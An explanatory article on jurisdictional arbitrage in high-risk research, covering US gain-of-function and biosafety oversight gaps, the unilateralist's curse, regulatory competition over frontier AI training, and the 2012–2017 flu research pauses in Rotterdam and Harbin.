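# Jurisdictional arbitrage in high-risk research and frontier AI training

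## What national review covers and how research falls outside it

Jurisdictional arbitrage is the practice of choosing where to do something because the rules there are weaker or absent. For research, the most important rules are those of national review, which is a country's official or officially required assessment of research before it starts or while it runs. This review usually covers only work done on the country's territory or funded by it. Scientists, funds and data routinely cross borders, so research can take place where no reviewer has authority over it. Most known cases involve pathogen experiments, embryo editing or clinical trials, and the same issue now arises for the training of the most capable AI models.

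Gain-of-function research of concern is research that could make a pathogen more transmissible or more harmful. "Gain of function" alone means that a genetic change gives an organism a new or stronger ability, which happens constantly in nature and in ordinary laboratory work. In 2016 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, proposed adding "of concern" for the small subset of experiments that might produce a pathogen able to cause a pandemic. Supporters hope to learn which natural mutations to watch for, while critics fear that an accident could start the kind of outbreak the researchers want to prevent. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), a review from the audit office of the US Congress, found broad consensus that the work carries safety and security risks, but no broad agreement on how far it has led directly to vaccines or treatments.

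Heritable genome editing means changing the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that the change passes to descendants. Editing a sick adult's blood cells affects only that adult, but an edit to an early embryo can end up in every cell of the resulting person, including the cells that make eggs or sperm, so later generations can inherit any mistake along with the intended change. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first births from edited embryos in 2018.

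A frontier AI training run is the computation that produces one of the most capable AI models of its time. A developer runs many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, adjusting the model's internal numbers until it performs well on a huge body of data. The chips and processing capacity, or compute, are bulky and expensive, but the trained model is a file that the developer can copy and run elsewhere. Training requires no pathogens or embryos and usually no human subjects, so the review committees in biology and medicine have no authority over it.

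### Local committees and national bodies

Most review starts locally. An institutional review board (IRB), known in many countries as a research ethics committee, must approve research on human subjects before it begins. Universities and hospitals often run their own. Members read the study plan, weigh the risks to participants against the expected benefits, and check that participants will understand what they consent to. They can demand changes or refuse approval. Institutional biosafety committees play a similar role for laboratories that do genetic engineering. In its *Request for Comment* (2026), the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, calls IRBs, biosafety committees and animal care committees the "three foundational pillars" of institutional oversight.

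An IRB exists to protect the people enrolled in a study. The Common Rule, the main US regulation on human subjects research, tells IRBs not to consider the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings. A virologist who works only with cells and animals has no human subjects, so no IRB reviews the plan, even though an escaped virus could reach people on every continent.

National bodies exist partly to deal with risks of that size. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, traces the US versions back to a 2013 framework for experiments on H5N1 bird flu and finds the same three parts in each successor: a description of the experiments that need higher review, a set of principles they must satisfy, and a review above the level of the funding agency. The 2013 framework had seven mandatory criteria, including that the virus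 could arise through natural evolution and that no safer method could answer the same question. The agency could not fund a project that was refused at the higher level, but it could still decline one that was approved. The higher review was meant to make the decision somewhat independent of an agency with its own interest in the project.

Current U.S. rules divide review between local and national bodies. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued on July 20, requires researchers to judge first whether a proposal might amount to "dangerous gain-of-function research", the policy's somewhat wider term, which also covers harm to animals and crops. If it might, the researcher and a local review entity of at least five experts weigh its risks and benefits. Once an agency is considering the grant, they write a full assessment and a plan to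 reduce the risks. A single national body, with members from security and law enforcement as well as science and public health, then advises the agency, within 90 days if practicable. Work that meets the full definition cannot receive federal money. Further review depends heavily on the researcher's first judgment, and the national body may audit up to a quarter of the negative answers each year.

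### The facts that bring research under review

A reviewer can act only when some fact, called a trigger, connects the research to the reviewer's country. Five triggers are in common use or at least available, and a single set of rules may combine several.

| Trigger | Example | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | US agencies may not pay for dangerous gain-of-function research | Work on private or foreign money |
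| Territory | Anyone in the United States who holds a pathogen on the federal select agent list must register | The same work across the border |
| Institution | A university with NIH grants for genetic engineering must follow NIH safety rules in such projects even when someone else pays | Institutions without such grants |
| Researcher's nationality | US criminal law on biological weapons follows US nationals abroad | Foreign scientists who can do the same work |
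| Sale of a product | The US drug regulator checks whether foreign trials met good clinical practice, the international standard for running trials, before it relies on their data | Work that leads to no product, and harm done before anyone applies to sell one |

Funding is the convenient trigger for review because an agency can write a requirement into its grants without a new law, but the requirement binds only those who take the money. The 2026 policy acknowledges in a footnote that stopping dangerous gain-of-function research by all US entities would take further legislative action, and it leaves privately funded work to an interagency group. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, an executive order of May 2025 had already called for a strategy on research without federal money, which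 earlier policies had not covered. Epstein had concluded that covering private work would need either new regulations under existing statutes or new legislation.

The rules on synthetic DNA now have the same limit. On November 5, 2026, the White House issued a policy requiring recipients of federal life sciences money to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's commentary *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* points out that private laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from other suppliers, and that a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening.

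The institution trigger narrows this gap considerably, since few universities could give up all their public grants to free one project from review. The 2026 policy applies this trigger to reporting. An institution with federal life sciences funding must disclose each year any dangerous or potentially dangerous gain-of-function work that it does with other money. The policy only strongly encourages institutions with no federal funding to set up equivalent oversight, and warns that failing to do so may affect their eligibility later.

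Nationality is the rarest of the five. Governments use it far more readily for outright prohibitions, as in the weapons example, than for review. The closest the 2026 policy comes to using nationality is a bar on funding research that an "individual of concern" conducts outside the United States. Officials are to list such individuals by name or category, and the government withholds only its own money.

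### Two sets of laboratory rules and the space between them

US oversight of dangerous microbes shows how such gaps arise within one country. US guidance sorts laboratory precautions into four biosafety levels. Level 3, or BSL-3, is for microbes that can cause serious or lethal disease when inhaled. Level 4 is for the deadliest microbes, usually those without a vaccine or treatment.

Under laws that Congress passed in 2002, the Federal Select Agent Program registers the people and facilities that handle pathogens and toxins on a list, regardless of who funds the work, and violators face fines. Of the 230 entities registered in 2024, the program classed 17% as commercial and 5% as private. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024) counted 68 agents and toxins on the list and found no overarching federal law on laboratory safety with enforceable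 penalties beyond this program's.

The select agent program does not cover a microbe that is off its list, however carefully laboratories ought to handle it. SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, belongs to the second-highest of four risk groups, but its natural form is not a select agent. Critics say a list assumes that we already know what to worry about. The 2026 policy replaces lists with a judgment about an experiment's likely outcome, but it applies only where federal money is involved, and the statute that binds everyone else still uses a list.

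The other set of rules, the NIH Guidelines, covers work with recombinant or synthetic nucleic acids, which in practice means genetic engineering, and following them is a condition of NIH support, according to NIH's comparison of its current and proposed rules (NIH, 2026). The Guidelines do not cover growing an unmodified pathogen.

So neither set of rules covers a laboratory that studies an unlisted, unmodified pathogen, even at a university with many NIH grants, or a company that genetically modifies an unlisted pathogen with its own money. Schuerger, Abdulla and Puglisi (2022), in *Mapping Biosafety Level-3 Laboratories by Publications*, conclude that many BSL-3 experiments fall outside both sets of rules and that some of the laboratories are not registered with the US government. Since no complete list existed, they searched about two million scientific articles for mentions of BSL-3 work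 and found 148 American institutions. This method misses any laboratory that does not publish. GAO has repeatedly recommended that one federal body evaluate all high-containment laboratories, including those doing private pathogen research, but as of December 2025 the government had not acted.

The amount of risky work in this gap is hard to estimate. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific estimated in 2023 that about a quarter of US research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector, and the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) repeats that figure. But most pathogen research is not gain-of-function research of concern, and the Congressional Research Service had earlier said it was unclear how much of the private share would qualify for special review. The figure is best read as the share of human pathogen research that funding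 rules may miss, rather than as a measure of how dangerous that research is.

In August 2026 NIH proposed to replace its guidelines with a policy that would also cover unmodified pathogens, toxins and prions. The draft still applies only to institutions that receive NIH money, so that half of the gap would remain.

In December 2022, local officials in Reedley, California found an unlicensed laboratory in a warehouse. Inspectors from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) later identified at least 20 potentially infectious agents there from their labels. According to the US House Select Committee on the CCP, which investigates the Chinese Communist Party, the CDC told local officials that most of the material it could identify was outside its authority because it was not on the select agent list. The CDC also declined to test the coded and unlabelled vials, the committee says.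 Officials afterwards reported a freezer marked "Ebola", which is a select agent, but they had destroyed the contents under a court order before anyone tested them. The committee disputes a CDC official's claim that the law forbade testing the unidentified vials, so poor enforcement may have contributed as much to the failure as the limits of the list. Howell (2026), in *Two Illegal Biolabs Reveal Gaps in U.S. Biosecurity*, argues for extending oversight to private actors, but acknowledges that the operator, who packaged counterfeit medical tests, may have been just an opportunist.

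### Relocation, substitution, concealment and outsourcing

Defenders of the existing American rules sometimes argue that stricter ones would drive research overseas. The Congressional Research Service records this argument but gives no count of projects that have left. Anyone counting them would first have to define "leaving", because the word covers quite different events, and each would require a different government response.

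In relocation, the same people or company move their work to another country. The home government often keeps some influence over them, because they may still want its grants or want to sell in its market. It can also pass an extraterritorial rule, which applies to conduct outside its borders.

Substitution occurs when one country stops a line of work and groups already established elsewhere do it instead. Because nobody moves, the first country can't prevent this by applying its rules to its own scientists abroad. Strictly speaking, this is not arbitrage, since nobody chose a place for its rules, but the risk to the world may be just as great. The capacity for substitution in pathogen research is widespread. Schuerger and colleagues found institutions that publish BSL-3 work in 58 countries and territories, including 69 institutions in China, and found no international body that monitors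 or regulates such laboratories. To prevent substitution, a government needs other governments to adopt comparable rules, or a way to make the results harder to sell or publish.

In cases of concealment, researchers keep the work in the same country but hide it from the reviewers who should see it, as He Jiankui did. The law already applies to this work, so extending its reach abroad would not help. Inspections, duties to report and protection for colleagues who speak up help by making discovery more likely.

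When a sponsor outsources research through a partner, it stays at home and an institution in another country carries out the sensitive part. *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales* (Koblentz, 2018) examines a case in which the American company Tonix commissioned a team at the University of Alberta to recreate horsepox virus, a relative of the smallpox virus. Neither US nor Canadian rules on research open to misuse covered the project. Tonix took no federal life sciences money, so it was exempt at home as well, and the case is poor evidence that the company went to Canada to avoid review. It does show that a project spanning two countries can fall outside both countries' oversight systems. The natural remedy is a duty on whoever commissions or pays for the work. Governments can already impose such a duty on a subaward, the part of a research grant that a recipient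 passes on to another institution, but a private contract like this one involves no grant to attach it to.

Published figures rarely separate these routes. If a type of experiment becomes rarer in one country and more common in another, the cause could be relocation, substitution, or a sponsor funding a partner abroad. Telling these apart requires tracing individual researchers and their funding, and there may be no figures for concealed work.

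## When moving research pays, and why one permissive country can be enough

Someone who can choose where to do a piece of research will weigh the review at home against the review elsewhere, and then ask what it would take to move. The decision comes down to an inequality. Work moves when

C(home) > C(abroad) + M + L + E

C is the cost of review in a given country, M is the cost of moving, L is the funding, sales and publication lost by moving, and E is the expected penalty.

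The cost of review includes delay, compliance and the risk of refusal. Delay adds to salary costs and may let a rival finish first. Compliance takes staff time, paperwork and whatever safety measures the reviewers require. The risk of refusal is the chance that the reviewers say no, multiplied by the project's value in profit, reputation or career to whoever decides whether to move. The inequality leaves out harm to other people unless a government adds it, for instance through a penalty, so a move can make good sense for a company and still be bad for the world.

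Moving requires premises, equipment, local permits and staff who are willing to relocate. A group that leaves may also lose its national grants or struggle to publish, and regulators at home may reject its data. The expected penalty is the chance of detection times the size of the punishment, and it is zero if the home country has no rule against doing the work abroad.

Some invented figures show how the terms interact. Suppose a project is worth $10 million to a company. At home, delay and compliance cost $1.5 million and the chance of refusal is 30%, so the expected cost of review is $4.5 million. Abroad, delay and compliance cost $0.3 million and the chance of refusal is 5%, so the expected cost is $0.8 million. Leaving would therefore save the company $3.7 million on review. But if moving costs $2 million, the company loses $1.5 million in grants, and there is a 10% chance of a $5 million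 fine, the expected cost of leaving is $4 million and the company stays. If the chance of refusal at home rises to 40%, the saving rises to $4.7 million and the company leaves.

The company can also apply at home first and move only if it is refused. By then refusal is certain and the money spent on the application no longer matters, so the company compares the full $10 million with the $4.8 million that review abroad and the move would cost. A ban therefore gives a company a much stronger reason to move than a slow or expensive review does, at least for projects valuable enough to be worth moving.

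### Whether firms move to escape regulation

People who worry about a "race to the bottom" expect firms to leave for countries with weaker rules, and governments to weaken their own rules to keep them. United Nations University's *AI Governance Arbitrage* applies the first concern to AI, warning that fragmented governance encourages arbitrage by developers who find one country's safety audits too burdensome. The idea has been studied most for pollution rules. Economists call it a pollution haven effect when a country tightens its environmental policy and the affected industries then export less or attract less foreign investment.

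In at least one clear case, tighter regulation in one country shifted polluting work to another. In 2009 the United States tightened its air-quality standard for lead, and airborne lead fell sharply near the affected plants, most of which recycled batteries. Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen, in *North-South Displacement Effects of Environmental Regulation*, found that exports of used batteries to Mexico then rose markedly and that Mexican recycling plants increased production relative to comparable industries. Birth outcomes worsened within two miles of those plants compared with areas slightly farther away, so a general decline in Mexican infant health is an unlikely explanation. This looks more like substitution than relocation, since the batteries crossed the border and plants in Mexico processed them.

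The wider evidence is weaker. Saleem and Gozgor (2026), in *Concerns About Green Regulation Pushing Industry to Pollution Havens May Be Overstated*, describe it as mixed, with effects that are often small. A simple correlation between strict rules and departing factories can mislead, because governments tighten rules when pollution rises or industry is already changing. Mobility differs greatly between industries. Cement and steel plants depend on local infrastructure and customers, while some chemical producers can shift part of their output fairly easily. Saleem and Gozgor also examined trade between South Asia and the mostly rich countries of the OECD, where one might expect to find a pollution haven. Some pollution-intensive exports from South Asia had grown, but the pattern weakened when they used industry-level data, and other forces such as changing demand mattered at least as much.

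These findings fit the inequality, in which a high cost of moving keeps work at home, better than they fit a general race to the bottom. They do not show whether governments weaken their rules in response, which is the other half of the race-to-the-bottom claim. They also apply imperfectly to research, because environmental rules mostly make production more expensive, whereas a research reviewer can refuse a project altogether. A small average effect is also less reassuring when a single project could do the damage. The average would hardly change if 99 virology groups stayed at home and one left to do an experiment that could start a pandemic.

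### One permissive country among many

Suppose each of N countries would independently permit a project with probability p. All of them refuse with probability (1 − p)^N, so at least one permits it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. The table uses p = 0.1 as an illustration, not an estimate.

| Situation | Countries that might permit | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|---|
| A single country decides | 1 | 10% |
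| Twenty countries decide separately | 20 | 88% |
| 15 of the 20 adopt a common refusal | 5 | 41% |
| Only three countries have the needed inputs | 3 | 27% |

Even if twenty countries are each fairly strict, at least one is therefore likely to permit the project. Making all of them stricter helps less than one might expect. If every country halved its chance of permitting the project to 5%, the chance that at least one permits it would still be 64%. A need for scarce inputs can restrict a project more than a fairly broad agreement among countries, which matters for frontier AI because it depends on large numbers of advanced chips. The work will move to a country that permits it only if the inequality also favours going there.

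The formula fails when countries' decisions are correlated. If all twenty follow the same expert advice and always decide alike, the chance that at least one permits the project is just 10%, and adding more countries that follow that advice doesn't raise it. Correlation can also increase the chance. Suppose exactly two of the twenty will permit the project, because a couple of governments see an advantage in doing so whenever the rest refuse. If each country is equally likely to be one of the two, each still has a 10% chance of permitting the project, but it is certain to be permitted somewhere.

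The estimate for a common refusal is probably too optimistic for a similar reason. The countries that join are likely to be the ones that would have refused anyway. If each of the 15 members had a 2% chance of permitting the project without the agreement, and each of the five outsiders a 34% chance, the average would still be 10%. Which countries join matters far more in this example than how many do, because the agreement covers 15 of the 20 countries but lowers the chance of at least one permission only from 91% to 87%.

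### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that honest error, without laxity or self-interest, is enough for a government to permit a dangerous project. In the paper's model, N agents each want to act only if an initiative would serve the common good. Its true value is V\*, but each agent sees V\* plus a random error of its own. When V\* is negative, an agent still goes ahead if its error exceeds −V\*. If F is the cumulative distribution function of the errors, this happens with probability p = 1 − F(−V\*), and the chance that at least one agent goes ahead is again 1 − (1 − p)^N.

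If an action's true value is −1 and agents' estimates of it have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, a single agent wrongly proceeds about 16% of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one proceeds is about half. The group's average judgment may be quite accurate, but the action goes ahead if the most optimistic member favors it. The name "unilateralist's curse" comes from the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize. In one of the paper's hypothetical examples, twenty nations could each cool the planet by releasing sulfate aerosols. Nineteen decide against it, but one goes ahead, and the temperature falls for everyone.

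The proposed remedy is a "principle of conformity", under which agents in this position become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the bias. They can share their data and reasoning before anyone decides, although this may be slow and the information itself is sometimes hazardous. Each agent can also ask what it should believe if it were the most optimistic of all. In one version of the model, two agents should each act only when their own estimate exceeds 0.54, rather than zero, and four agents only when it exceeds 1. Agents can also keep their own opinions but defer to the group's decision, for example through a majority vote. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they paused recombinant DNA research until a conference at Asilomar, California, could agree on guidelines the following year.

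An individual scientist can defer to others' judgement by obeying national law, but as Bostrom and colleagues point out, this recreates the unilateralist's curse between nations. The government with the most favourable view of the work is the most likely to allow it. Treaties that need every country's consent have the opposite problem, because the country with the least favourable view of the agreement can block it.

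The essay *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that the curse is not inherent in collective action, because agents who allow for their own fallibility largely escape it. That is right, but to escape it a national reviewer would have to know that other countries face the same choice, and roughly how many. The model also leaves out self-interest. Governments may disagree about a project because its benefits would go to one country and its risks to all, and better reasoning would not settle that disagreement.

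### What happened when tax havens signed up one by one

The campaign against bank secrecy tested how well partial agreement works. In April 2009 the G20 threatened sanctions against tax havens that did not sign at least 12 treaties to share bank information on request. The havens signed more than 300 by the end of the year, almost a third of them with each other. Johannesen and Zucman (2014), in *The End of Bank Secrecy?*, tracked the money using confidential data on bank deposits. A treaty between, say, France and Switzerland reduced French deposits in Switzerland by about 11%, but no significant amount returned to France. Depositors moved funds to havens that had no treaty with their home country, and the total held in havens was the same two years later. Johannesen and Zucman conclude that one "big bang" agreement would work better than a sequence of treaties.

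Governments later came fairly close to that. Under the Common Reporting Standard, which countries began to implement in 2016, banks report foreigners' accounts every year without waiting for a request. In 2025, 125 tax administrations took part. *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency?* (Parrinello, 2026) reports that in Denmark the standard closed about 70% of the gap between the tax due on offshore wealth and the tax paid. But the standard produced no response in havens that enforced it weakly, and the United States, the world's largest financial centre, has not joined and runs its own system.

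Wide membership probably explains only part of the Danish result, because automatic reporting is also stronger than reporting on request. Money is much easier to move than a laboratory, so the 2009 treaties are nearly the worst case for an agreement that only some countries join. Still, depositors found the countries that had not signed, and the havens with the fewest treaties gained deposits at the expense of the others.

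### The case for letting rules differ

The same arithmetic can favour differing rules. Suppose a project is safe and useful, but each regulator has only a 10% chance of recognising this. If one body decided for the whole world, the project would go ahead 10% of the time. With twenty independent regulators, the chance that at least one would approve it is 88%, and the country that went first would produce evidence that might change minds elsewhere. Differing rules also help governments learn which kinds of review catch real problems and which only slow people down, a comparison they couldn't make under a single global rule.

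Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is not at all clear that universal conformity would have improved on history, since much progress came from mavericks whom their contemporaries opposed. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasizes this concession. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of unilateral action better than its failures, and that scholars in past ages may have been so deferential that the curse offset their bias against acting alone. Modern science rewards originality and being first, so that offset may have largely disappeared.

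The disagreement depends mainly on whether the harm from a mistake stays in the country that made it and whether it can be undone. Tieman, Oliboni and Campos (2025), in *Assessing global pandemic risks from emerging infectious diseases*, modelled how leaks from high-containment laboratories would spread through international travel over 30 days. Leaks in India accounted for about 30% of the expected infections worldwide, leaks in the United States for 11% and leaks in China for 6%. The ranking is uncertain because the model estimates the chance of a leak from laboratory floor area and written law rather than actual practice. But any such leak could cross borders within weeks, so a country that tries out permissive rules for this work also puts its neighbours at risk. Diversity in national rules is much easier to defend for research whose harms would be local and reversible.

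### Regulatory competition over AI

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold apply ideas of regulatory competition to AI in *AI regulation* (2025). They describe a game in which a government first decides whether to regulate, and companies then comply or evade. The government can tolerate evasion or step up enforcement, including by applying its law abroad. As a last step, a company may withdraw from the market. In the inequality, enforcement raises the expected penalty, and withdrawal means giving up sales.

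They see four possible outcomes between countries. Governments may keep their own rules and accept some arbitrage ("benign fragmentation"), or they may harmonise their rules. One large market may in effect set the standard for everyone, as when Apple adopted USB-C chargers worldwide after the European Union required them. Or rules may diverge so far that companies must build separate products or leave some markets. Governments therefore face a trade-off between loose coordination, which leaves gaps for companies to exploit, and strict but differing national rules, which split the market. An essay on ProMarket argues that such divergence hurts small firms most, because only large ones can afford to operate everywhere.

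Lancieri and colleagues expect countries to insist on their own rules in the areas that matter most to them, such as compute and training data, and to cooperate selectively elsewhere. They read the US executive order of January 2025, which rescinded several AI safety measures, as a possible invitation for companies to shift operations to the United States. The permissive country may therefore be one where many of the leading developers already work and so have no need to move. Lancieri and colleagues also warn of regulatory capture, in which companies bend the rules towards their own interests. A believable threat to leave could help a company do this, even if it never leaves.

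Their framework classifies the possibilities but does not measure how often companies move. Most of its AI examples concern where companies sell. Meta and Apple, for instance, delayed or avoided launching their latest models in Europe. A company can withhold a product from one market without moving any of its training, and one that trains under permissive rules may still want European customers.

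## Pathogen experiments abroad during the US funding pauses

Between 2012 and 2017, some of the most contentious experiments on flu viruses stopped twice, first because the scientists agreed to stop and later because the US government withheld funding. These pauses are probably the closest we have to a test of whether halting pathogen research in one country pushes it into another. Most of what we know about their effect abroad comes from two laboratories, one in Rotterdam and one in Harbin, in northeastern China.

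### The voluntary moratorium of 2012

By 2011, H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the people known to have fallen ill with it, but it rarely infected humans and did not spread easily between them. That year, two NIH-funded groups revealed that they had altered the virus to spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Ron Fouchier led one group at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin-Madison.

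In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a moratorium on work that made H5N1 more transmissible in mammals, amid a dispute over whether journals should print the details of such work. Epstein recounts that they planned to stop for 60 days but stopped for a year. The moratorium had no legal force, but because it depended on the researchers' consent, it could work in any country and with any funder.

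On January 23, 2013, the researchers declared the moratorium over in countries that had settled their rules. Scientific American's *Research into Contagious Bird Flu Starts After Moratorium* listed the Netherlands, Canada and China among the places where work could resume. The US government had not finished its policy, so laboratories it funded had to wait.

Fouchier also had European funding, and he told the Associated Press that he would use it to start new experiments within weeks (Neergaard, 2013, *Scientists to resume work with lab-bred bird flu*). By the time NIH and its parent department published their H5N1 framework on February 21, he had been back at work for about a week, according to WFIT's *Feds Set New Rules For Controversial Bird Flu Research*. His lead over the American laboratories was therefore about a week, plus however long NIH took to review their proposals.

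Fouchier's group stayed in Rotterdam, under Dutch law, and only the funder changed, so this was not relocation. A laboratory with a second source of funds can evidently avoid a rule tied to funding without crossing a border. It is less clear that this led to riskier research. Anthony Fauci of NIH told the Associated Press that the original experiments would have passed the new review too, although his agency had funded them and had an interest in saying so.

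Fouchier also applied for NIH money under the new framework and won approval to study two families of bird flu. That made part of his work subject to US decisions again.

### The funding pause of 2014

In the summer of 2014, US government laboratories reported several accidents. Staff had shipped live anthrax that should have been inactivated, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus, and contaminated a milder flu virus with H5N1. None of the accidents involved gain-of-function experiments, but they raised doubts that even the best laboratories could contain a pathogen.

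On October 17, 2014, the White House and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, announced a pause in funding. According to HHS's *U.S. Government Gain-of-Function Deliberative Process and Research Funding Pause* (2014), the government would release no new money for projects likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals. Coronaviruses cause SARS and MERS, which are severe respiratory diseases. The head of a funding agency could exempt work that was "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security". Officials expected to have a permanent policy in less than a year, but it took them three years and two months.

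In a Q&A that November, HHS said it had stopped work under contracts but had asked researchers with existing grants to pause voluntarily. It also encouraged scientists without US funding to pause, but could not require them to.

Published counts of the affected projects differ mainly because officials gave them at different times. In November 2014, HHS said that NIH had identified 18 projects and warned that the number might change as it discussed the experiments with the researchers. According to *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research* (Shea, 2014), those 18 grants and contracts involved at least 14 institutions. For comparison, the NIH institute that funds most such work issued 1,008 grants in the 2013 fiscal year. When the pause ended, NIH director Francis Collins put the total at 21, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial,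 High-Risk Virus Research*. Officials may have identified the other three during their discussions with the researchers.

By December 18, 2014, NIH had exempted seven projects, five on MERS and two on flu, and had not yet denied any request, according to CIDRAP's *News Scan for Dec 18, 2014* (2014). Collins's final figure was ten, which TheBlaze (2017), citing the New York Times, divides into five on MERS and five on flu, so all three later exemptions must have gone to flu projects. The other 11 projects remained on hold. According to Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*, Collins called them "probably obsolete" by the end and expected anyone who wanted to resume to write a new proposal.

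The MERS exemptions came quickly because that work probably should not have been paused. The researchers were adapting the virus to sicken mice so they could test drugs and vaccines. They argued that the changes would make the virus worse for mice but not for humans, and KRCU's *NIH Allows Restart Of MERS Research That Had Been Questioned* (2014) reported that this persuaded even Thomas Inglesby, a prominent critic of the ferret experiments. The count of ten exemptions out of 21 therefore makes the pause sound weaker than it was for the experiments that had originally worried people.

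The counts also depend on agencies' judgments of their own work. The minutes of the government's biosecurity advisory board (NSABB 2014) record that an internal board at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had decided that the pause did not cover the agency's flu projects. The Department of Agriculture had decided the same about its bird flu studies because they used poultry rather than mammals. Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist and critic of gain-of-function research, questioned the CDC decision at the meeting.

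### Rotterdam and Harbin

In October 2014 Fouchier received stop-work orders from NIH. He did not apply for an exemption, but he asked the government to define the experiments of concern more clearly so that he could continue the rest. When the pause ended three years later, he said that his NIH-funded work had been "on hold for several years now", according to KENW's *NIH Lifts Ban On Research That Could Make Deadly Viruses Even Worse* (2017). The American decision had stopped experiments in the Netherlands, where similar work had been free to resume in 2013. NIH was also funding coronavirus research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology through a subaward.

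Fouchier's statements cover only NIH-funded work. They don't establish whether his laboratory did similar experiments with European money between 2014 and 2017, as it had in early 2013.

Work at the Harbin Veterinary Research Institute, part of China's Ministry of Agriculture, is the more obvious candidate for a substitute for the paused research. In May 2013 a team there reported in *Science* that it had made hybrids of H5N1 and the 2009 pandemic flu virus, and that some of them spread through the air between guinea pigs. The paper came out just over three months after the moratorium ended, so it could easily look as if China had continued this work while others paused.

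CIDRAP's *Study* (2013), from the University of Minnesota's infectious disease news service, reports that the Harbin team said it had finished all its experiments before the moratorium began in January 2012, and that the moratorium kept it from going on to test the hybrids in ferrets. If the team's account is right, Harbin had been working in parallel with Rotterdam and Wisconsin and stopped when they did. A voluntary agreement among scientists would then have restrained a Chinese government laboratory that no American funding rule could reach.

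Andrew Pekosz, a virologist at Johns Hopkins University, thought the Harbin team had met the safety standards for American laboratories. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who sat on the US advisory board, replied in effect that good containment and a pause were not enough, and that a wider group should have discussed the experiments before anyone did them.

| Laboratory and funding | Moratorium, January 2012 to January 2013 | First weeks after it ended | US funding pause, October 2014 to December 2017 |
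|---|---|---|---|
| American, NIH money | Stopped | Waiting for US policy | Stopped or asked to pause, unless exempt |
| Rotterdam, NIH money | Stopped | Waiting for US policy | Stopped |
| Rotterdam, European money | Stopped | Restarted | Free to continue, but encouraged to pause |
| Harbin, no US money | Follow-up work stopped | Free to restart | Free to continue, but encouraged to pause |

The table shows what each laboratory was free to do, whether or not it did so. The 2013 paper doesn't show what Harbin did during the later pause, because its experiments were done more than two years before that pause began.

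### Review under P3CO

NIH lifted the pause on December 19, 2017, the day HHS published its Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight (P3CO) framework. P3CO applied to any "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen", meaning one that could cause a pandemic and that researchers had made more transmissible or more harmful, rather than to a list of named viruses. Like the 2013 framework, it required a review above the funding agency, in this case by a group at HHS. CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* describes eight criteria, including the 2013 test that no safer method could answer the same question and a requirement that the benefits justify the risks.

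Lipsitch called the framework "a small step forward" but saw a weakness in its test of whether a safer method could answer the same question. If a scientist asks whether one particular strain can easily evolve to spread between ferrets, he argued, only the dangerous experiment can answer with certainty, so the proposal will always pass that test. He thought such questions were not very useful, since every strain in nature is different.

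P3CO also continued to cover only government-funded research. In May 2016, the advisory board had recommended that the government find ways to oversee all gain-of-function research of concern conducted in the United States or by US companies, regardless of who funded it. NSABB (2016) records that this was meant to include US companies' work at foreign sites, which would have required an extraterritorial rule.

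HHS says it reviewed four projects under the framework. Two were studies of how bird flu viruses spread in mammals. NIH had funded both before the 2014 pause, then redirected them to other research, and referred them to HHS for review in 2018. The reviewers found no safer way to answer their questions, asked for changes to reduce the risks and increase the benefits, and approved both. Funding for the paused experiments became available in 2019, and NIH's support for both projects has since ended.

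In 2019 the reviewers rejected the enhanced-pathogen portions of one of the other two proposals, which came from a network of flu research centres, and NIH funded only the rest. In 2024 they rejected the second, which consisted mainly of such work, and NIH funded none of it.

An anonymous scientist almost certainly described the 2024 case in Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work*. The scientist's team applied to NIH in February 2022 to study mutations in the virus that causes COVID-19. The team argued that the project did not need special review because it used a weakened virus that could not compete with the strains then circulating, but NIH overruled them. The agency rejected the application in July 2024, partly because so much time had passed that the results might no longer be useful. "But these rules aren't everywhere," the scientist said, and wondered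 who would do the work if American-funded teams did not.

Two of four reviews ended in refusal, one after more than two years, which would matter a lot to a researcher deciding whether to look for another funder. But four cases are too few for a reliable refusal rate, and HHS does not report whether anyone later did the rejected experiments with other money.

### Whether research moved abroad

No published study appears to have measured whether the pause shifted research to other countries. Sources mostly discuss such a shift as a prediction. A month after the pause began, Shea listed it as one potential harm, alongside delayed results and scientists leaving the field. KENW reported that some scientists wondered about it as the pause continued. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, later mapped about 7,000 papers on gain-of-function and loss-of-function research worldwide, but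 this mapping does not isolate the effect of the pause.

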